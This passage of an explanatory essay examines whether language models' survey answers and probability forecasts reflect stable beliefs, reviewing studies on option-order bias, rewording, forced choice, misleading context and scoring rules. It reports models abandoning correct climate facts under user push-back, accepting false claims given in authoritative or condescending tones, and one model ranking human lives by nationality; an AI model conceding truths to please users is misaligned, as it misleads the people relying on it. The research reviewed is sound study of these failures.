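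This does not settle whether any of the models believes it. People also get most of their beliefs from books and each other, and two pupils who learned from the same textbook that whales are mammals both believe it. The source of an answer matters less than whether the model stays consistent with it in other conversations. If a model really believes that people conform, it should also mention conformity when a user asks why a jury reached a bad verdict, and it should not readily agree with a user who says most people follow the evidence. ModelCompare asked one question in one form, so its poll can't show whether the models believe their answer or only produced the most likely completion of a request for something provocative.

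### Reordering the options

Older models often changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options were swapped, which should make no difference to someone with an opinion. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, income and health insurance. For each question, they took the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens "A", "B" and so on, and rescaled them to sum to 100%.

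They then repeated the questions with the options in different orders and measured how much more often than chance a model chose the letter A. With $k$ options, this "A-bias" is

$$P(\text{"A"}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 70% whichever of two options the letter stands for, an A-bias of 20 percentage points. Its answers will seem to describe a population that is 70% male if "male" comes first, and 70% female if "female" does. The average over both orders is 50%, and nothing about men or women has affected that result.

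All 43 models showed substantial A-bias, a tendency to choose the option labelled A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning did not reliably remove it. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders of the answer options, the base models' answers were close to evenly split on almost every question. This undermined earlier claims that models represent the views of particular groups, because a model that answers nearly at random will look most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided.

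The census questions are an unusually hard case, however, because a language model has no sex, income or health insurance. An even split may be about as sensible as any other reply. The experiment is good evidence that models can favor an answer because of its letter, but much weaker evidence that they have nothing to report on questions where they could have a view. Its most recent models are also from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation, far behind those of 2026.

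### Rewording the question

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The test then places them on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used it in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* to examine how researchers had measured the politics of language models.

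They wrote ten versions of the sentence that introduces each statement, such as one asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion", and tried them on the two models that complied most readily, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They set the temperature to zero to remove random variation. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did on 14. Each model's two most extreme results were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the same chart.

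Those counts include any statement on which at least one of the ten wordings produced the opposite answer, so two wordings picked at random would have disagreed less often. Both models also stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire by pointing to this kind of consistency. It accepts that fixed choices leave out much of what a model might say, but cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way politically across many different tests.

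A model's overall leaning can be steady even when its answers to single statements vary, because a total over 62 statements averages out the variation. A model with a 65% chance of giving the left-wing answer to each statement, independently, would often contradict itself when asked the same question twice. But it would give around 40 left-wing answers on the whole test, with less than a 1% chance of giving fewer than 31. So a researcher could correctly call the model left-leaning and still learn very little from its one-word answer about taxes on the rich.

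Zaller and Feldman's account of human survey answers predicts the same pattern, in which a stable mixture of considerations produces unstable replies. This pattern fits the constructed-answer view well. On the reported-belief view, the model's real belief would have to be its general leaning, which few people who ask for a one-word answer are trying to find out.

Translation is a more drastic rewording. In November 2026, UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and University College London published *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, which tests newer models in several languages. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), models averaged 88.6% correct in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, and 78.3% in Swahili. If the questions were the same, at least a tenth of the answers must have changed between English and Swahili. Some of those changes probably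 reflect poor comprehension rather than the lack of a settled view.

### A free reply instead of a forced one

Ten of the 12 earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed had pushed models to choose one of the test's four options. One of those studies described this as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". To see what effect the pushing had, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the statements and the four options without telling them to choose one.

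Most models usually failed to choose an answer. Four of the ten never gave a usable one, the later version of GPT-3.5 gave only one, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral, failed to choose in about a quarter of cases. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, the models stressed that they could not express an opinion in 95%, argued both sides in 63%, and argued one side in 22%. Only 6% were outright refusals.

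The prompts then added pressure in stages, from an instruction to answer only with the label to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The older Mistral model complied with every instruction, every time. The Llama 2 models obeyed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the threats began, and the two GPT-4 models hardly ever gave a usable answer. Whether pressure produced an answer therefore depended on how the developer had trained the model to respond to orders and emotional blackmail, which has little to do with politics.

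Röttger and colleagues conclude that if a model has to be forced to take a side, we can't draw conclusions about it from the side it takes. A defender of forced answers could fairly reply that the answer a model gives when it isn't forced is also a product of training. Developers train models to say "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", so a model would say this whether or not it had a view.

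That reply would be stronger if models kept to their forced answers when they could respond freely. Röttger and colleagues also removed the options and asked for open-ended answers, as an ordinary user might, and the models' positions changed again. In one example, a model takes one position when forced to choose, another when shown the options without being told to pick one, and a third when it writes freely. The civil servant's vote is informative because she would defend it at dinner, but the model's forced choice did not match the position it took in open conversation.

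### Orderly preferences from forced choices

In 2025 a much larger forced-choice experiment seemed to contradict this sceptical picture. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), described 500 possible outcomes in short sentences, from small gifts of money to political events and human deaths, and had models pick the one they preferred from pairs of them. The models could reply only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each comparison with the options in both orders and then fitted a model in which every outcome $x$ has an average value $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$:

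$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ is worth one unit more than $y$ and the square root equals 1, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of large models well, and those of small models less well. Cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models become more capable. Some of the values were disturbing. For instance, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued human lives differently depending on the person's country.

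Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell replied to this style of research in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They tested the assumptions a survey needs to attribute a particular culture's values to a model, and found that the assumptions failed. Answers changed with the format of the question, similarity to a culture on some issues didn't predict similarity on others, and prompts that told a model to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects. When they repeated the comparison of lives with a neutral option, answers that treated the lives as equal largely replaced the apparent ranking of nationalities.

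The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. Outcomes in *Utility Engineering* range from trivial to catastrophic, so many of the pairs are far apart in value, while survey questions about culture tend to ask for fine distinctions. If a change of format shifts the value of an option by 0.3 units, it can reverse a choice between outcomes that are 0.1 units apart, but not between outcomes that are two units apart. A model could therefore rank most of the 500 outcomes consistently and still give unreliable answers about individualism or respect for elders.

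Averaging over both orders also puts a model that always picks "A" at 50%, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as indifference. That is reasonable if the model picks "A" when it has no preference, but a model that ignored the content would also end up at 50%, so the average for one pair can't distinguish the two. The ranking as a whole is harder to dismiss, because a model that ignored the content could not produce it.

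So of these experiments, *Utility Engineering* best supports the reported-belief view, at least for large differences in value. The neutral option is a serious problem for small differences. If a model rates two lives as equal when given that option but picks one when forced to choose, the forced choice is at most evidence of how it breaks ties.

### Adding misleading context

None of these changes gives the model a reason to think its answer is wrong. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added misleading context that did. They collected 995 factual questions that one version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. With the misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In their main example, Qwen reliably named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched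 to Jacob Palis, another Brazilian mathematician, when several other AI agents in the conversation had named Palis.

Xu and colleagues think that repetition misses the difference between a fact a model has merely memorised and one that fits into a body of knowledge. To measure this, they ask about the fact's neighbours, which might here be other facts about Viana's career. If $\hat p^*$ is the share of correct answers to the original question, and $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_m$ are the shares for the $m$ neighbouring questions, their neighbour-consistency score is

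$$S = \hat p^* \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i^{\,1/m}$$

A model scores 0.71 if it always gets the original right and gets the four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 50% and 50% of the time. Because the formula multiplies the shares, a single neighbour that the model never gets right makes the score zero.

The main experiment tested four open models on 2,000 facts, which had an average of nearly eight neighbours each. Xu and colleagues kept the facts that a model had answered correctly in every repeated run, then compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. In one test, other agents either gave a wrong answer or talked about the wrong person. The table shows how far accuracy fell in the model's immediate answer and after a further prompt to reconsider.

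| Model | High score, first answer | Low score, first answer | High score, reconsidered | Low score, reconsidered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% | 6.2% | 15.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 12.4% | 17.9% |

The drops are much smaller than in the pilot, so the drop to 33.8% should not be taken as typical. But every fact in the table had passed the repetition test, and those with low scores were still clearly more fragile than those with high scores. This is good evidence that checking related answers reveals something about stability that repeating one question does not. It also gives some meaning to the idea that a model believes a fact, since a belief ought to be connected to other beliefs. However, the connection is a matter of degree, and answers often changed even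 for the best-connected facts.

Reconsidering helped all four models, so they could still produce the right answer to some of the questions they had first got wrong. This suggests that the misleading text had temporarily outweighed the fact without erasing it. A single agent who gave the correct answer also helped considerably, as it did in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, where people contradicted what they saw to agree with a group.

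The wording of a false claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), Du, Kümpel and colleagues took 3,462 facts and wrote a false alternative to each in 19 styles. This produced almost 66,000 claims, for example that London is the capital of France. They tested the claims on 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and counted a model as persuaded only if it denied the true statement and affirmed the false one.

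Models accepted false claims more often when the claim appealed to an authority, and less often when the user sounded unsure or attributed the claim to someone's brother. These differences make sense, since a careful listener would respond the same way. But models were also more likely to accept a claim made in the tone of an adult talking to a small child, such as "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London," even though that tone adds no evidence. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were also effective, though the model may just be following what it interprets as an instruction. Larger models accepted false claims less than smaller ones, and instruction-trained models less than base models.

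### Pushing back

In the harshest of the common tests, researchers dispute answers that the model has got right. For the UNESCO and University College London report, they did this with 15 models' correct answers to climate questions, first simply disagreeing, then claiming expertise, and finally presenting fabricated evidence. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points and that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first step.

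All 15 models gave in to pressure on some questions, but accounts differ on how many endorsed false statements. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that every model eventually confirmed false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. The UN's own news story, carried by Global Issues, attributes such endorsements only to some models. Either way, the number of correct answers fell by about a third, so most survived all three steps.

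A model that changes its answer after an objection is not necessarily being spineless, because an objection can be evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right after an objection are the odds before it, multiplied by

$$\frac{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{answer right})}{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{answer wrong})}$$

Suppose users object to 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.2. After an objection, a model that was 60% confident in its answer should drop to about 23% confidence and change its answer. A model that was 95% confident should drop only to 79% and keep its answer. One that was 99.9% confident, as a well-informed model should be about carbon dioxide, should stay above 99%.

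A bare "I don't think that's right" can therefore justify giving up a shaky answer but not an established scientific fact. A model that gives up the fact anyway may never have had much confidence in it, or may have conceded only in words, to be agreeable. Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, favours the second explanation, and told UN News that AI "could just abandon a scientific fact to be more agreeable to the user". The experiment can't confirm this, since both explanations predict the same reply. A new conversation wouldn't help much, because the model would no longer see the objection and would presumably go back to its first answer.

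Because the bare objection came first, researchers tried claims of expertise and fake evidence only on the answers that had survived it, which were harder to change. The figure of eight in ten therefore doesn't show that a bare objection is more persuasive than evidence. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to try each kind of pressure on a fresh set of answers.

Tests of whether answers survive pressure would also have to include objections to wrong answers. If every objection is mistaken, the test measures only how often a model gives way, and a model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score, although it would be useless to a user with a valid correction. A model with real beliefs should give way more often when it is wrong, and more readily to good evidence than to bad.

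Not every current model gives way so quickly. Sam Illingworth points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026) that the report gives no results by model for this experiment. In December 2026 he tried the same kinds of pressure on Claude, Gemini and the free version of ChatGPT, using three false claims about the climate in 27 conversations. None of the models changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false, while ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations.

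Nine conversations per chatbot are too few to estimate a rate, and Illingworth used only three claims. His results still conflict with any suggestion that all models usually give in as soon as a user disagrees. They also show how much the kind of pressure can matter, since four of ChatGPT's five retreats came after he said he was a climate scientist. Deferring to an expert is more sensible than deferring to a bare objection, but it was still a mistake here. Climate scientists hardly ever make the claims he was making, so ChatGPT should have doubted that he was one.

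## How the form of the question changes a forecast

An objection or a claim of expertise gives a model something to respond to, but changing the form of a question should not change the forecast. Asking for the chance that a tram line will open by June, and then for the chance that it won't, gives the model no new information about the line. If the forecast still changes, this is a framing effect, a change caused by presentation alone.

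Researchers mostly look for framing effects in average accuracy over many questions, but a change of format can shift individual answers a lot while barely affecting that average. A person who asks one question and gets "30%" needs to know how much that number would have changed under another format.

### One estimate or five

The most detailed comparison of formats here uses everyday inferences about photographs, not forecasts of events. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) uses 240 pairs, each consisting of a photo caption (the premise) and a hypothesis about the scene. Each pair comes with one sentence that makes the hypothesis more likely and another that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby.

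Jhang planned 23,400 queries to 15 configurations, each a model with specific settings and a specific way of running it. Two small open models, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, got all 240 pairs, and the other 13 configurations got 120.

In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of the hypothesis from the caption alone, with the supporting sentence, and with the undermining one. If $p_S$ and $p_W$ are the answers with the supporting and undermining sentences, the average movement in the right direction is

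$$s = \frac{p_S - p_W}{2}$$

The starting estimate cancels out. In every configuration, the forecasts moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points, so they do respond to evidence.

Jhang asked each question in two formats, one of which asked for a single probability. The other asked for five probabilities, each with a weight for how likely the model thought that estimate was, and Jhang took the weighted average. The table shows the results for six of the configurations. An answer counts as extreme if it was at most 5% or at least 95%.

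| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |

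Single estimates cluster at the extremes. Asking for five estimates instead of one reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. It also reduced movement in every configuration except Claude Sonnet 5.5, where the small increase could be due to chance. The reduction in movement was severe in some small models and modest in the strongest ones.

Part of the drop in extreme answers comes from averaging. Suppose a model gives 98% a weight of 0.6, and gives 90%, 80%, 70% and 50% a weight of 0.1 each. The estimate with the most weight is 98%, but the weighted average is about 88%. So fewer extreme answers don't show that the model has become less confident.

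The choice of summary can even reverse the result. One caption described an older woman at a computer, and the new sentence added that she was standing at a counter in an Apple Store. Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, gave its largest weight to 15%, which fits a display computer, and smaller weights to 35% and 55%, which fit a laptop she had brought in for repair. Judged by the estimate with the largest weight, the new sentence lowered the model's probability by 60 points. Judged by the weighted average, it lowered the probability by 17 points, and judged by the unweighted average, it raised it by 17. Anyone who calls one of these results the model's real opinion has to explain why that summary is the right one.

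When the two small models gave single estimates, 16% to 29% of the new sentences left their answers unchanged. Jhang suggests that models often repeat a familiar round number when the evidence is too weak to move them to the next one. If so, a format that allows finer answers could reveal sensitivity to evidence that rounding had hidden.

Rounding seems to have hidden real updates in GPT-6.1 Sol. The share of unchanged answers fell by about five percentage points, and the share that moved in the right direction rose by nearly as much. In OLMo, the weak model, rounding had mostly hidden noise. Its unchanged share fell from 29% to about 1%, but the share that moved in the right direction rose by only four points, while the share that moved in the wrong direction rose by 24.

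These figures are averages over many items. When Jhang repeated a single-estimate prompt, the two answers differed by an average of 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 7.7 for OLMo and 9.6 for Qwen3 8B. A five-point shift on one question is therefore weak evidence that the form of the question affected a small model's forecast.

### A fact or something someone said

Jhang also varied how the prompt introduced the new sentence. Half of the prompts that included one used "Here is something else you learned", and the other half used "Someone said that". The second wording reduced movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of 15 configurations. Jhang could not establish a reduction in the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 4B.

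Most of this probably reflects the strength of the evidence rather than the framing, since hearsay is weaker than an established fact and should move a forecast less. But if the models had only been discounting the source, their answers should have moved a shorter distance in the same direction. In the seven configurations where Jhang compared the two rates, answers also moved in the wrong direction more often with hearsay. In one scene with two college football players, Gemma 4 26B's answer went from 80% to 0% when the prompt stated as fact that the players were all ten years old, but rose to 100% when the prompt only reported someone saying so. The model may have rejected the claim as absurd, but that doesn't explain why its confidence rose.

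No one has established how much a reasonable person would change their estimates on these items, so the results can't show whether models change theirs too much or too little. The direction labels are also imperfect, since people who checked the original dataset thought about 9% of the sentences labeled as undermining the hypothesis supported it.

### A word in place of a number

A user may ask a model for a word, such as "unlikely", instead of a percentage. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested what probabilities 19 models assign to 11 such words. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but generally assigned them higher probabilities. The average model assigned about 51% to "possible", while people assigned it 37%. A reader who takes a model's "unlikely" in the usual human sense will therefore tend to underestimate the probability the model assigns to the word.

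In the study's test of converting a number into a word and back, GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B missed by more than 27 points, which is worse than the 25-point average miss of a program that ignored the word and always answered 50.

A one-word answer inevitably loses some precision because the vocabulary is coarse. If a model uses $k$ evenly spaced values, each covers $100/k$ points, and the average distance from the middle of that range is a quarter of its length, or $25/k$ points. GPT-5.4 returned only nine different numbers, so its average error would have been about 2.8 points even if it had been perfectly consistent. Its actual error was 5.0 points. A one-word answer from a strong model therefore preserves the rough size of the forecast but can't distinguish 20% from 25%. With some weak models, the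 answer preserves almost no information about the forecast.

### Dates and ranges

Forecasters can ask about timing by fixing a date and asking for the probability that an event happens by then, or by fixing a probability and asking for the date. Both questions concern the same curve, which shows how the probability rises over time, so a model that gives 2040 as the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening should also give 50% when asked how likely the event is by 2040.

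Human experts don't reliably give consistent forecasts when the form of a question changes. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers from which Kauk took his question about catastrophe. In that survey and its predecessors, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years tended to forecast later arrival than those who gave years for fixed probabilities.

Other changes of wording had much larger effects. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see what could justify a gap of 69 years. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 5%. When the question specified that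 the cause was human inability to control AI, the median was 10%, even though the more specific event can't be more likely than the general one.

Framing therefore affects experts in the field at least as much as it appears to affect the better models in Jhang's study, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. Each researcher answered only one of the two questions about tasks and occupations, so the gap shows that the group's forecast depends on the wording, not that any individual held both views. A model can answer both versions in separate conversations, so contradictions in a single model's answers are much easier to find.

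Observers can check a range for a tram line's opening date or a share price against the result, but they can't check a range for a probability, such as a "10% to 20%" chance that the line opens by June, because the line will either open by then or not. Such a range might still express how unsettled the model's estimate is.

Jhang's five-estimate format gives some support to that reading. In nine of 15 configurations, the five estimates moved closer together after a fact was stated directly and were farther apart when the same fact was presented as hearsay, as one would expect from a forecaster expressing uncertainty. However, the effects were small, and the spread depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-4.1 mini's estimates had a standard deviation of 22.3 points when it had to give each one a weight, and 7.9 points when it didn't. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 15.2 and 6.6.

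### Advice on how to forecast

Some users add instructions that help human forecasters, such as telling the model to start with how often similar events have happened. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 such prompts with a plain request for a percentage, using 100 questions about events in late 2024. The four models tested are now old: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

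They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecasts and the outcomes:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and the four models scored between 0.208 and 0.227.

Asking models first for the base rate, the historical frequency of similar events, improved the score by 0.011. Another prompt that encouraged reasoning in frequencies improved it by 0.014, while telling models to avoid round numbers worsened it by 0.011. With 37 prompts in the test, changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

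Only two prompts had a clear effect, and both made forecasts less accurate. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning, updating a starting probability on the evidence, worsened the score by 0.030. A prompt to propose, evaluate and select among answers worsened it by 0.033. Either change would eliminate most of the models' advantage over always answering 50%. In a second experiment, which added combined prompts and the early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, no prompt reliably improved accuracy.

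The prompts had more effect on the forecasts themselves. On average, forecasts were 13.4 percentage points away from 50% with the plain prompt, 15.9 with the base-rate prompt and 19.9 with the Bayesian prompt. The average forecast hardly changed, at 45.3% with the plain prompt and 47.6% with the Bayesian one, so the Bayesian prompt pushed forecasts towards both 0% and 100%. It also made them less accurate.

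One prompt allowed models to decline if they believed they couldn't forecast the question. About 159 of its 400 requests went unanswered, accounting for 38% of the 419 missing answers in the experiment. Under the other prompts, fewer than 2% of answers were missing. So on roughly two questions in five, the usual format obtained a number that the models would have withheld if invited to. The models may have learned to decline when invited, but the result still makes it harder to assume that they had a forecast behind every number.

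### Rewordings, opposites and votes

Ordinary rewording does little harm to newer models' forecasts. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), Yang, Mahns and colleagues tried several formats on 100 events from Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark built from questions on prediction markets, where people bet on real events. They tested a shorter version of their standard prompt, a longer one, and one in another model's words. They also asked for the probabilities of both Yes and No, and averaged the two forecasts for Yes that these implied. If a model gives 70% for Yes and 40% for No, its combined forecast for Yes is 65%, the average of 70% and 60%. In another format, the model voted yes or no ten times, and the share of yes votes became the forecast. The table shows the Brier scores.

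| Format | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Yes | 0.165 | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.196 |
| Average over four wordings | 0.160 | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.192 |
| Yes and No combined | 0.158 | 0.165 | 0.164 | 0.180 | 0.203 |
| Ten yes-or-no votes | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.231 | 0.238 | 0.267 |

No rewording changed any model's score by more than 0.010, which is about the size of the statistical uncertainty. Combining the Yes and No probabilities improved calibration in four of the five models, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that models lean too far towards Yes. Coherence includes whether the two probabilities sum to 100%, and how forecasts change when a prompt contains irrelevant remarks or asks about many events at once.

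Voting was much worse. As in Keeling and Street's *Fight Club* example, a model that is 70% sure should give the same answer every time, so ten votes turn its 70% into 100%. If the event really has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. Forcing a model to answer yes or no therefore loses much of the information a percentage would give.

### Judging the evidence piece by piece

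A questioner can also avoid asking for the final probability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, gave models a fixed set of evidence for each question. In the ordinary format, the model read everything and gave a forecast. In theirs, the model saw one piece of evidence at a time and judged how strongly it supported each outcome. Their program turned these judgements into numbers and combined them with a starting probability, using Bayes' rule:

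$$P(\theta \mid e_1,\dots,e_n) \propto P_0(\theta)\prod_i P(e_i \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible outcome, $P_0$ is its starting probability, and each $e_i$ is a piece of evidence. Suppose the tram line starts with a 40% chance of opening on time, or odds of 2 to 3. A completed safety test is three times as likely if the line will open on time as if it won't, and a strike threat is half as likely. Multiplying the odds by 3 and by 0.5 makes them even, so the forecast is 50%. This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, so the program keeps just one piece from any group that shares a source.

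The separate format clearly improved the Brier scores of GPT-5.4 mini (from 0.274 to 0.210) and Grok 4.20 Fast (from 0.297 to 0.192). Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly, DeepSeek V3.2 got slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite hardly changed. The benchmark mixes forecasts with questions that require finding information, so the scores do not measure forecasting alone.

Chen and colleagues examined where the gain came from on a smaller test set. The ordinary format, in which the model reads everything at once, scored 0.269. Adding the same starting probability to that format improved the score to 0.251, and the full piece-by-piece method reached 0.206. Without a starting probability, the piece-by-piece method scored 0.281, worse than the ordinary format. Base rates look more useful here than in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the program has to use them, whereas a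 model prompted to use them may not.

It is unclear whether the result is the model's forecast, because the model never states the final number and may never have represented it. If the model gives 80% after reading all the evidence, but its separate judgements imply 55%, then either it didn't combine the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, or the program assigned the wrong strength to those judgements. On the reported-belief view, the two numbers should be close.

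### How equal scores can hide different numbers

Average scores are a poor way to tell whether individual forecasts agree. In this invented example, one model answers four questions, each asked in two formats.

| Question | Outcome | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | No | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | No | 10% | 40% |

Both formats have a Brier score of 0.085 and are equally well calibrated, because each gives the same four percentages with the same outcomes. Yet their forecasts differ by 30 points on every question. A researcher who compared only the scores would conclude that the choice of format doesn't matter, but a user who asked question 2 would get a strong or a weak forecast depending on the format.

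Averaging the two forecasts reveals the disagreement. For forecasts $a$ and $b$ of an outcome $o$,

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-o\right)^2 = \frac{(a-o)^2+(b-o)^2}{2}-\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

Averaging the forecasts improves the score more when they are farther apart. In the example, the gain is $0.3^2/4$, or 0.0225, and the averaged forecasts score 0.0625.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much the wordings in Prophet Arena changed individual answers. With four forecasts, the gain from averaging equals their variance. For the five models, averaging gained only about 0.0015 to 0.0035 over the typical single wording, which implies a standard deviation of roughly four to six percentage points between wordings, close to the noise Kauk found when he reran a question. So those models' forecasts were fairly stable under rewording, with no large disagreements behind the similar scores.

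But Prophet Arena's prompts normally include recent news and the current market price. A model that stays near the price will give a similar answer however someone words the question. People who ask a chatbot for a bare probability usually supply neither, so the answers they get may be less stable.

In the *LEAP* experiments, quite different forecasts got similar scores. When Chen and colleagues halved the strength of the evidence in their formula, the Brier score rose only from 0.206 to 0.217, and when they doubled it, the score rose only to 0.214. Suppose two outcomes start even and the evidence favours one of them by 4 to 1. At normal strength, the forecast is 80%. Halving the strength takes the square root of the ratio and doubling it squares the ratio, so the forecast becomes 67% or 94% respectively, which could lead to very different decisions.

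The Brier score barely penalizes errors of a few percentage points in small probabilities. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 5% has an expected score only 0.0016 worse than one who says 1%. A model that rounds up to the next multiple of 5% will therefore have only a slightly worse average score, but it can overstate the risk of a rare disaster by a factor of five.

Developers' choices can change the numbers too. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained five copies of gpt-oss-120b on the same questions and rewarded each with a different scoring rule. Under all five rules, a forecaster does best on average by stating its true probability. For the Brier score, a forecaster whose probability is $q$ and who states $p$ expects a penalty of

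$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. If training only taught the model to report a credence it already had, all five copies should have moved towards the same numbers.

The probability a language model states depends partly on how its developer scored its forecasts during training. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of a language model on different scoring rules. The copies trained on the Brier and logarithmic rules were almost equally accurate on 965 new questions, at 0.1648 and 0.1653, but they differed in calibration and in how they used the probability scale. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 5.7 points for the Brier copy, 4.3 for the logarithmic copy, and 9.5 for a copy whose rule put most of its weight near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, and the rules may have changed how the copies reasoned as well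 as how they reported probabilities.

### What current accuracy shows

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as professional forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which the forecasting platform Metaculus published in December 2026, compares ten professionals with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals' combined forecasts led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, their lead was about 20 points.

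Forecasts this accurate must carry information about the events, so the systems can't be producing numbers at random or repeating a stock figure. This limits what the constructed-answer view can claim, because even a forecast that a model constructs when someone asks must draw on real knowledge or evidence.

An accurate forecast doesn't establish that the model believes it. On Prophet Arena's full set of 1,367 events, as of October 2025, the market price had a Brier score of 0.187, and GPT-5, the best model, scored 0.184. A short program that copied the price from its prompt would have matched nearly all the models without believing anything. To attribute a belief to a model, we would need evidence that the forecast also affects its other behavior, such as which bets it accepts.

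The Metaculus result is also about combined forecasts, which can be accurate even when the individual forecasts disagree, because averaging cancels errors in different directions. It is much weaker evidence about the single forecast a model gives when someone asks once, in whatever format they chose.

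## Whether a model's probabilities fit together

Researchers can test coherence without waiting for outcomes, even on questions such as the chance of an AI catastrophe. In the invented tram example, the model gives 30% for an opening by June and 75% for no opening. These add up to 105%, so they can't both be right, whatever happens in June. On the reported-belief view, such contradictions should be small even when the answers come from separate conversations.

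### Betting against a forecaster

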